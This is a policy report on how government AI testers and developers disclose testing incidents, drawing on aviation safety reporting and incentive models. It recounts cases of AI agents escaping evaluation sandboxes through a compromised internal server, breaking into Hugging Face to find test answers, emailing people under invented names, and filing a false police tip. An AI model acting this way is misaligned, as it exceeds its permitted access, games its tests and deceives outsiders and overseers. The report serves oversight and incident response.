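Airlines also voluntarily give the FAA safety data. To encourage this, the agency adopted *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), a regulation known as Part 193, which lets it designate information as protected from disclosure. The agency must first find, among other things, that the information is voluntary, that it relates to safety or security, and that disclosing it would discourage people from providing more of the same type, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to review and update the regulation, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

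Part 193 protects only the copy of the information that was submitted voluntarily, not the same information if the FAA obtains it another way (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An airline therefore cannot make a problem secret by being the first to report it. Under a comparable rule, the NTSB withholds voluntary safety data only if they are unrelated to its investigative authority and disclosure might discourage others from volunteering information.

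For AI, this suggests a distinction between what a developer tells a tester and what the tester finds out. If a company mentions that its staff once saw a model tamper with a test, the tester has good reason to keep that confidential, because otherwise the company might not mention the next case. But if the tester sees the model do it in a government test, the observation belongs to the tester. A developer could reply that it also gave the tester access voluntarily, and that publishing the results will discourage it from granting more. But by that argument, every finding about an unreleased model would be confidential, and the public would learn only what developers were willing to disclose.

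### NASA's pilot survey

NASA itself once went too far in protecting companies. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) observed that accident records contain little about flights on which the crew prevented an accident, although pilots could learn a good deal from them. ASRS covers only those flights that someone chooses to report. NASA tried to measure how often things went wrong through the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Between 2001 and 2004, its interviewers telephoned more than 20,000 pilots and asked what they had experienced. NASA chose the pilots instead of waiting for volunteers because, as the National Academies explained, valid conclusions about a whole population require a probability sample.

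The Associated Press requested the results under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused in 2007, saying their release could damage the airlines' commercial welfare and public confidence in the airlines. The refusal became news, and a House committee held a hearing that October. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the commercial reasoning there and promised to publish the results. NASA released a redacted version on 31 December.

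The data revealed much less than the secrecy had led people to expect. The National Academies found that the questionnaires combined answers from very different parts of the industry in a way analysts could not undo, and that many questions were flawed. Some asked for things a pilot would probably not know without a post-flight analysis, some defined the event vaguely, and some had no clear link to safety. Researchers could use the answers to find topics for a better survey, but not to work out reliably how often dangerous events occurred or whether flying was getting safer.

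NASA had two legitimate reasons to be cautious about releasing the NAOMS survey data. Details in the answers might have identified individual pilots, which redaction could have prevented, and readers might have taken the figures too literally, which a frank account of the method could have addressed. Instead, NASA cited the airlines' commercial interests, which made it look as if it was suppressing evidence of a scandal when the data were weak. The ASRS uses confidentiality to protect people who report their own mistakes, but NASA extended the same kind of protection to companies that had not reported anything. A government tester might be tempted to protect an important AI developer in the same way when a finding is inconclusive.

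### Where AI testing differs

ASRS can hide a pilot among thousands of others, but CAISI has testing agreements with only five developers. A de-identified report about one of their unreleased models could therefore refer to five companies at most. A rival or well-informed journalist could often identify the developer from the date of the test or a description of some unusual behaviour. The other four companies would also be under suspicion without having done anything. Removing a name may achieve little, as when OpenAI referred to "another lab" that readers could identify by following a link.

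It is also easier in aviation than in AI testing to name a product without identifying who was involved. NASA removed aircraft makes and models from the database until 1995, but researchers can now search for problems with a particular aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. Many airlines and crews fly the 737, so naming it doesn't identify any of them. An AI model usually has only one developer, so a tester who names the model also identifies the company.

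A tester could reduce the risk by pooling reports from several countries and publishing them after a delay. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which records a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, proposes trusted intermediaries that would share anonymised or aggregated incident information. This could work for general lessons, such as a common fault in cyber ranges. It would work badly for a rare event, because readers could identify the event from the same details they need to learn from it.

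The incentives also differ. The FAA can offer pilots relief from a penalty because it can impose one. AISI and CAISI do not punish developers, so they can offer only confidentiality in exchange for candour. The experts in London thought that enforcement powers would undermine the voluntary access these institutes have. It would therefore be unwise to let the institutes penalise developers just so they can waive the penalties.

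A tester reporting on a developer's model is also unlike a pilot confessing to an error. Individual employees are more like that pilot, such as whoever gave AISI's agents the wrong prompt in July, or an engineer at a developer who noticed a problem and did nothing about it. They may speak more freely if their names are kept confidential, which is a reason to protect staff but doesn't apply to their employers.

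A government body that tests AI models is not an independent investigator when its own test goes wrong. Because the FAA's rules or controllers may have contributed to an aviation accident, the agency is automatically a party to the NTSB's investigation but has no say in the finding of cause. AISI designed the July test, ran it, investigated it and wrote the report. Under aviation's rules, it would have supplied and checked the facts, and someone else would have judged its decisions. AISI also had a say in the scope of METR's planned review, whereas a party to an NTSB investigation must follow the board's instructions.

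This also weakens the case for copying the NTSB's rule on who may speak. The board can reasonably ask for silence because it is independent, can compel evidence and will eventually make its docket public. If AISI had imposed the same rule in August, the public would not have had OpenAI's separate account. A tester whose conduct is in question should agree on a publication date with the developer, but should not control what the developer says about the tester.

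The factual preliminary report is easier to adopt, but it contains only part of the evidence, so the NTSB warns journalists not to infer a cause from it. Early figures can also mislead readers about how models compare, as AISI's August count did. A tester should therefore state which comparisons its figures cannot support.

### A rule for choosing the channel

The experts in London favoured mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. Aviation divides its cases in roughly the same way, by the amount of damage. Under that standard, AISI's July incident would have gone into the confidential channel, because the institute found no resulting real-world harm. But the attack had reached real people, and other testers needed to learn from it. Keeping it confidential would have repeated the failure before the TWA crash, when one company's lessons from a narrow escape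 did not reach the next crew.

For AI tests, a better dividing line is whether the incident reached anyone outside the test. If it did, the tester should report it publicly under its own name, even if there was no damage. It should do the same if someone involved acted deliberately or may have committed a crime, though the police may then need to take over, as they do from the NTSB. Confidential reporting is better for incidents that stayed inside the test and arose from an honest mistake or an unexplained oddity, as long as the lessons are eventually made public with identifying details removed.

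A safeguard weakness or a dangerous capability does not fit well into either confidential reporting or public investigation, because it is a property of the product and there may have been no mistake to report. The closest precedent is NASA's alert, which goes to whoever can fix the problem, followed by a public record.

| Incident | Channel | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts against people or systems outside the test | Public investigation | A report that names the tester, with a factual account first and causes later |
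| Somebody acts deliberately or may have committed a crime | Public investigation, or the police | As much as the criminal inquiry allows |
| A model behaves oddly inside a sealed test | Confidential report | De-identified lessons, pooled with other cases |
| Staff make an honest error that affects nobody outside | Confidential report | The flaw and its remedy, without names |
| The tester finds a safeguard weakness or dangerous capability | Private alert, then a public finding | The existence of the problem, with sensitive methods removed |

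One incident may need both confidential reporting and public investigation. In July, AISI's faulty prompt and the attack on GitHub were parts of the same event. The institute was right to admit the prompt error publicly, because readers needed to know about it to interpret the agents' behaviour, but they did not need to know who had made it. Staff could have described their mistakes to a confidential interviewer while the public report covered the institution's responsibility.

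A tester could abuse this rule by classifying an embarrassing incident as internal. One safeguard, suggested by Part 193, would be to keep the report confidential but not the event. If a maintainer, a journalist or another tester revealed the same event, the first tester could not refuse to discuss it on the grounds that somebody had already reported it in confidence.

Someone other than the tester should also classify incidents. NASA does not let ASRS analysts keep working for the FAA or the airlines, and it draws on retired controllers and mechanics as well as active and retired pilots. An AI equivalent would be harder to staff, because many of the people who can interpret an agent's transcript work for the developers or the testers. The Frontier Model Forum has a working scheme for confidential exchange and is exploring how to share information with governments, but its members are the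 companies whose models the reports would cover.

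## Agreeing disclosure terms before access is granted

A government tester can report an incident publicly only if its agreement with the developer permits it, so the two need to settle the terms before the tester receives the model. Once a test has gone badly, the developer knows what it stands to lose and can bargain over every sentence of the report, using access to its next model as leverage. Critics of firm terms usually object that publicity will make developers withdraw from testing. Developers do have reasons to dislike publicity, including damage to reputation, legal liability and closer attention from regulators, according to experts whom The Future Society brought together in London. Whether these concerns would lead a company to refuse testing depends on what it gains from a test and what it would lose by refusing.

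### A simple model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to grant access. Testing brings it a gain, G, because government experts look for flaws at little cost to the company. Refusing has a cost, R, such as bad publicity or annoyed officials. But with probability q the tester will find an incident that it publishes, and publication will cost the developer L. The developer grants access if

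G + R > qL

Suppose G = 4, R = 2 and L = 30, in any unit of money. A developer accepts if its expected loss from publication, qL, is less than G + R = 6, so q must be below 0.2. A developer with q = 0.1 expects to lose 3 and accepts, while one with q = 0.3 expects to lose 9 and refuses. The riskier model therefore goes untested. The tester's record is also misleading, because it shows an incident rate of 0.1 when the average across the two developers is 0.2.

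The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured L for an AI developer, and with other values both companies might accept, or both might refuse. The model can still show how different terms might lead the riskier developer (q = 0.3) to accept.

| Terms | G + R | qL | Riskier developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 6 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | Refuses |
| Time to fix the flaw first, which cuts L to 15 | 6 | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | Accepts |
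| Accuracy review, which cuts q to 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Undecided |
| The tester publishes who grants access, which raises R to 6 | 10 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | Accepts |
| The developer can veto publication, which cuts L to 0 | 6 | 0 | Accepts |

Giving the developer time to fix a flaw before disclosure reduces L, because the developer can announce the fix along with the problem and attackers can no longer use what they read. In this example, the developer accepts once L falls below 20. An accuracy review reduces q by removing mistaken reports. In the table, a third of the reports the developer fears are assumed to be mistaken, perhaps because the tester blamed the model for a fault in the test. AISI's faulty prompts in July make that a reasonable worry. In this example, though, a review alone is not quite enough for the developer to accept.

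If developers can veto publication, all of them take part, but the public may learn nothing. A tester that judged its terms only by how many companies signed would always choose the veto, so it should also count the incidents that reach the public. With immediate publication, only the safer of the two developers takes part, and the public hears of an average of 0.1 incidents per round of testing. If developers get time to fix flaws before publication, both take part and the average rises to 0.4. If they have a veto and always use it, the average is zero.

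The model probably overstates the danger of withdrawal, for two reasons. First, it assumes that an incident stays secret if the developer refuses the test, but customers or researchers may find the same flaw after release. If the probability of that is 0.15, testing raises the riskier developer's chance of bad publicity by only 0.15. Its expected loss from granting access is then 4.5, so it accepts. Second, incidents may be getting harder to keep secret. In October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

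The other reason is that G can differ between companies. A company with a riskier model has more to learn from a test, and would generally rather hear of a flaw from AISI than from its customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release. If G were 8 for the riskier developer, it would accept even immediate publication, because 10 > 9.

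### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a more general argument against the fear of withdrawal. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a seller may gain little by hiding a product's quality if buyers know the seller could reveal it.

In a simple example, four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and each can publish its score or keep it private. If all four stay silent, customers assume each has the average score, 60, so the developer with 90 does better by publishing. The average of the silent group then falls to 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 40, and the developer with 50 publishes. Customers can now work out that the last developer has the worst score, although it has revealed nothing.

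If customers reason this way about testing, they will suspect that a developer that refuses access has something to hide, which raises R. Publication also does less damage, because customers already expected some bad news.

The argument is weaker in practice. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) pointed out that silence is hard to interpret when outsiders do not know whether a company has anything to disclose. People may also fail to infer that silence means bad news. In an experiment from Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. The first player tended to hide low numbers, but the second was not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high.

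AI customers are in a worse position than those guessers, because they often don't know that a tester asked for access to a model. A government tester can change this with little effort by publishing a list of its requests, with the model, the date of access and whether that was before or after the model's release. The list should also give the reason for any refusal, because some refusals have innocent reasons, and readers are more likely to assume the worst if none is given.

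Secret terms make a refusal even harder to interpret, because a company that turns down terms it has not seen may simply be cautious. In August, Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. If the framework is not published, companies that did not attend the White House briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

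### What the public knows about existing agreements

Only the outlines of the American testing agreements are public. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The fullest official description is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the same month. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST lists information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, but its announcement does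 not mention publishing results, warning affected third parties or reporting incidents. If CAISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it found nothing, chose not to publish or had promised not to.

Less is known about AISI's terms. AISI has announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind on its website, and in August it described itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters. These statements are less informative than its conduct after the July incident, when it named two developers within a week. Its agreements either allowed this or did not prevent it. But other testers cannot copy terms they have not seen, and if AISI and a developer later disagree about what they promised, they will have no public text to cite.

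### Whether developers kept granting access after August 2026

Developers were giving testers late access, or none, well before AISI published anything embarrassing about them. Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had released models without letting AISI test them first, and that OpenAI and Meta had not given it pre-release access either. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking a safety pledge over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company had shared with AISI only after release. Neither case can be a reaction to an incident report, so a model's absence from pre-release testing is poor evidence that publicity drove its developer away.

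The August 2026 report was a better test, because it named Anthropic and OpenAI and described behaviour that neither would have chosen to advertise. OpenAI kept granting access. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model the week it was released in early September, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that same week without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. People familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that it had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic also released the model to the general public as Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone could test that version, but AISI's cyber tests need one with fewer safeguards.

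Anthropic's model had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in July, and a month after AISI's report only Anthropic held a model back. Those facts alone could suggest that Anthropic was punishing AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported another possible explanation: the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An administration official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic's announcement had already described Mythos 5.1 as available only to American organisations, and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

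The official's account does not fully fit the timeline, because AISI had tested Astra three weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the White House may have applied its policy unevenly. By late September, Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had then dropped its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before the first report. Twelve days after the reversal, AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of the July attack. AISI's analysis was unflattering to Anthropic's model and drew on transcripts that researchers at both organisations had studied. Anthropic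 would probably not have helped AISI produce more publicity if it had been trying to punish the institute for it.

On balance, the White House's request explains Anthropic's conduct better than resentment does. The episode also shows that a developer willing to grant access may face pressure from a government that objects, which the model leaves out. But OpenAI and Anthropic are only two companies, and both already published a good deal about their own incidents, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a developer that prefers to publish nothing would act.

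### The clauses an agreement needs

Developers also want terms settled in advance, so a tester can negotiate for these terms rather than ask for them as a favour. The review of outside testing that OpenAI promised after the July incident covers how the company agrees on a test's scope, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping a run. None of these points conflicts with publication, so a tester can offer commitments on them in return for the right to publish.

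Every other duty in the agreement depends on how it defines an incident. The agreement should use the broad definition of a testing incident, because the narrower American one leaves out safeguard weaknesses and dangerous capabilities that the tester set out to find. The parties should also name an outsider to apply the definition, since a developer could otherwise block a report by denying that anything had happened. Until that person decides, both sides should treat the event as an incident.

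The duty to warn affected third parties should not depend on anyone's permission. A maintainer with malicious code in a project needs to know what the agent did, which accounts it used and what to remove, but under a broad confidentiality clause some of this might count as the developer's information. The London experts noted that such clauses typically prevent companies from seeing one another's data, so nobody can trace the cause of an accident. The agreement should exempt any information a victim needs to find and repair the damage, as well as staff reports of hazards to the authorities. The Future Society wants legislators to void non-disclosure agreements that companies use to prevent such reports, but a tester and a developer can already write this exemption into their own contract.

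Pre-publication review should last a fixed number of days. The NTSB gives companies at least ten days' notice before it discloses their commercial information, which is a reasonable starting point. In that time the developer can correct errors, point out secrets and offer evidence that the tester missed. The tester decides which changes to accept, and publishes when the period ends even if the developer has not replied. Fixing a flaw needs a separate deadline, because a company can check a factual account in days even if a repair takes months. An account of harm to outsiders should not have to wait for the repair.

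Developers will share more information if they trust the tester to protect real trade secrets. The agreement should list these by type, such as model weights, the inner workings of a filter and plans for unreleased products. The developer should mark secret material when handing it over, because a claim of secrecy is less credible if the developer first makes it after seeing a draft it dislikes. As with the safety data that airlines volunteer, protection should cover what the company supplied, not what the tester observed itself. The fact that an incident took place should never count as a trade secret.

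The parties must also decide who announces an incident. In August, AISI and OpenAI each published an account of AISI's incident, but the public heard about Irregular's only from OpenAI. A government tester should keep the right to publish its own report, and the developer should be free to publish one too on the agreed date. If a victim or journalist reveals the incident first, both should be able to respond immediately, because staying silent would no longer protect anyone.

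Most disputes will be about whether a particular passage reveals a secret or a dangerous method. The agreement can name a reviewer, with a security clearance if necessary, who reads the passage and decides within a week. Meanwhile, the tester publishes the rest. The agreement also needs to cover what happens if the reviewer never decides or the two sides keep arguing. If the whole report stays private until both agree, the developer can block publication by waiting.

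A contract for voluntary access cannot stop a developer that loses such a dispute from withholding its next model. But it can require the developer to give notice and a reason, and allow the tester to publish both. This requirement would have been useful in September, when the public had to learn from newspapers that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 and, two weeks later, a possible reason. Duties concerning past incidents should continue after access ends, so that a developer cannot stop a report already under way by withdrawing.

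The agreement should be public, apart from any classified details. Legislators could then see what the tester had given up, and a developer could not easily demand a veto over disclosure if another had already accepted terms without one.

### How mandatory access would change the bargain

If the law requires access, R becomes the penalty for refusing. In the example, the riskier developer accepts immediate publication once that penalty exceeds 5. The tester no longer needs to offer secrecy to get cooperation, although it may still want to give the developer time to fix a flaw to protect people whom attackers could target.

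Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the power to fine began in August 2026.

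The Commission can evaluate a model only to check compliance with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. It has no general right to test every model before release, which AISI tries to do by agreement. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets but does not require them to publish the incidents they find during an evaluation. A regulator could therefore have full access and still tell the public nothing, so a law on access also needs rules on disclosure.

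The United States has no such law, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

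Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that refused testing could not release its model, so R would be the entire value of the product and hardly anyone would refuse. But L would also rise, because an incident might now stop the release, not just embarrass the company. The developer would have to let the tester in but would have more reason to reveal as little as possible. It could supply the model while withholding the engineers who understand it, or answer each question as narrowly as the law allowed. The experts in London had a similar worry about compulsory incident reports, which companies may write only to satisfy the rule. They were equally worried about purely voluntary systems, in which companies fail to report serious harm. It would at least be harder to withhold information from evaluators working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

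One way to limit this problem is to have different bodies handle testing and enforcement. The Future Society recommends that institutes such as AISI provide technical expertise while regulators handle enforcement. A regulator could then order a developer to give the institute's testers access, and the testers would have no power to fine the company for what they found. This would only partly reassure developers, because the regulator could still read the published report.

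Britain still relies on consent, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He also called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check developers' risk management.

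International agreement matters because a British statute would not have solved the problem AISI faced in September. Parliament could require a developer to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If the company had also wanted to sell it in Britain, it would have had to choose between obeying British law and complying with a White House request.

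## Deciding whom to tell first, and how fast

A tester whose agreement with the developer lets it warn people still has to decide whom to contact in the first hour and who can wait. The order should depend on how much a delay could harm each party and what that party can do that the tester cannot. Before contacting anyone, staff should end the run and preserve the agent's logs, which show the accounts and systems the agent touched and therefore who needs a warning.

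### The usual order

Affected third parties come first, because they may have damage to repair and people of their own to warn. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The intrusion turned out to come from OpenAI's agents, running in a test, so OpenAI had records that could have helped with that assessment.

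The first message can be short, but it should give recipients a way to check that it is genuine, such as a phone number listed on the tester's official website. In July, AISI's agent emailed developers under invented names, so those developers would have had good reason to distrust another unexpected email from a stranger.

At about the same time, the tester should contact the platform where the agent was active. A platform can suspend accounts, preserve evidence and reach users the tester has missed. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes an agent that found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The platform can cancel all those credentials at once, while a tester would need time to trace the 14 users.

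The developer can check whether its model has done the same thing elsewhere, and suspend the model if necessary. The tester should usually tell the developer on the same day as the victims, but after them, because the developer is in less danger and has an interest in how the tester describes the incident. If the tester calls the developer first, an argument about who was at fault could delay the warnings to victims.

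The tester should also tell the national cyber agency on the first day, since other victims may already have reported the same attack. The police need to know if the agent may have broken the law or if a victim has called them. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An early call from the tester can spare the police a search for a human attacker when there is none.

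Other testers with the same set-up may be about to repeat the incident, or may already have had a similar one without noticing. The faulty set-up at Irregular, for instance, affected tests of several labs' models. A warning to them only has to describe the fault and how to check for it, and need not name a model or developer.

Regulators can usually be told last, because they can seldom limit the damage in the first hours and they need a fuller account to judge whether a company has broken a rule.

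### When the order changes

The developer should hear first if it alone can stop the activity. Suppose an agent obtains a key to the developer's service and uses it to run copies of itself on rented computers. The tester can end its own test run, but only the developer can cut off the copies. The developer should also hear first when the tester finds a safeguard weakness that has not yet harmed anyone.

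A safeguard weakness may affect several companies' models. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that whoever finds such a flaw has to file the same report with every developer it affects. A government tester is well placed to do this because it may have access to rival companies' models and can check which ones share the flaw.

The tester should tell the cyber agency first if the tester cannot identify the victims, or if the agent has reached a hospital or power network, because the agency is likely to know whom to call there. If lives are in danger, the tester should call the emergency services before anyone else. A tester that suspects somebody of deliberately causing the incident should speak to the police before contacting that person or their employer, so that neither can destroy evidence first. The tester should also give higher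 priority to a regulator that has the power to take a dangerous product off the market.

### How Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it

The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, but a government tester could easily make the same mistakes. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no direct internet access, and they downloaded software through an internal server called Artifactory. They used flaws in that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

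| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has taken over Artifactory with administrator powers, and take it offline. |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests. |
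| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and tells Hugging Face. |
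| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face therefore learned whose agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* describes one consequence of the delay. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with two of Anthropic's models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If OpenAI, which had run the agents, had come forward sooner, Hugging Face could have asked it about the attack.

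Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face quickly, on the day it found the credentials, and told the public a day later. Most of the delay came earlier, when its staff had seen parts of the problem but had not asked whether outsiders were involved. In early July they treated the takeover of Artifactory as a fault in their own infrastructure. They warned the vendor, which was right, and restarted the tests. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

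One of those signals concerned Hugging Face. On 26 May, in unrelated work, OpenAI's agents used the exposed credentials of six Hugging Face users and built a relay on Hugging Face's website to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent getting internet access it should not have had. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack. But if somebody had traced where the agents went, OpenAI would have had a reason to contact Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

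OpenAI and Hugging Face missed another chance to connect their investigations on the 17 July call, when they spoke as supplier and customer. OpenAI had the agents' records, and the traces of the attack Hugging Face was investigating turned out to include the name of OpenAI's server. It took three more days to make the connection. A tester that learns an unexplained AI agent has attacked somebody should search its own recent runs that day, before assuming the agent was someone else's.

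OpenAI had other people to notify. The agents had stored stolen material in someone's account on another company's service, and had taken over a customer's software on Modal, a cloud provider. Investigators who stop at the best-known victim can miss people like these, who are less likely to discover the problem themselves.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little damage. But a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police could not have known to discard it until Anthropic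 told them.

Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. It described the impact of these actions as minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet in training and evaluation.

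An agent can submit a false tip without breaking into anything, so a monitoring system designed to catch hacking could easily miss it. Staff need to check everything an agent sends to the outside world, including forms, emails and public comments, soon after each run. A promise to warn victims within a day of discovery would not have helped the Philadelphia police if discovery took most of the two months.

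### What the law requires

Three sets of laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and all of them put the duty on developers. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AISI and CAISI fall outside this definition because they test such models but do not train them. New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027, excludes them more explicitly, because New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body.

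Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply, sets exact deadlines that depend on the harm.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
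|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
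| What the public receives | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No required publication |

California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the full text of California's reporting section, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has New York's. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Members of the public will learn little about a particular incident from a summary with the names removed, so these laws cannot replace a tester's own report.

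#### Do events inside an evaluation count?

California and New York list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

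Neither state counts such deception if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A developer therefore has nothing to report if a model deceives it in a test of whether the model will do so, but the exception should not apply if the model does so unexpectedly during a hacking test. The duty to report covers any incident involving one of the developer's frontier models, whether or not the developer has released the model.

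AISI's July incident would probably still not have qualified, because the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case, because the agents forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls during a test of their ability to exploit software, not of whether they would escape. Lawyers could still argue about whether forging a credential counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly falls outside both laws.

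Reporting duties may have another gap when the US government runs the test. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. A developer might therefore not have to report serious harm caused by a CAISI test, even though it might have to report the same harm from an AISI test.

Under the EU's AI Act, too, every category of "serious incident" requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A sealed test of an unreleased model is therefore outside the Act, but a test in which an agent unexpectedly reaches real people is harder to classify.

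#### How a tester can start a developer's clock

A developer may first learn of an incident from the tester, and that message can start the developer's legal deadline for reporting it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The tester should therefore record when it told the developer and what it said. If the tester spends a week confirming the details before telling the developer, the state may also hear a week later.

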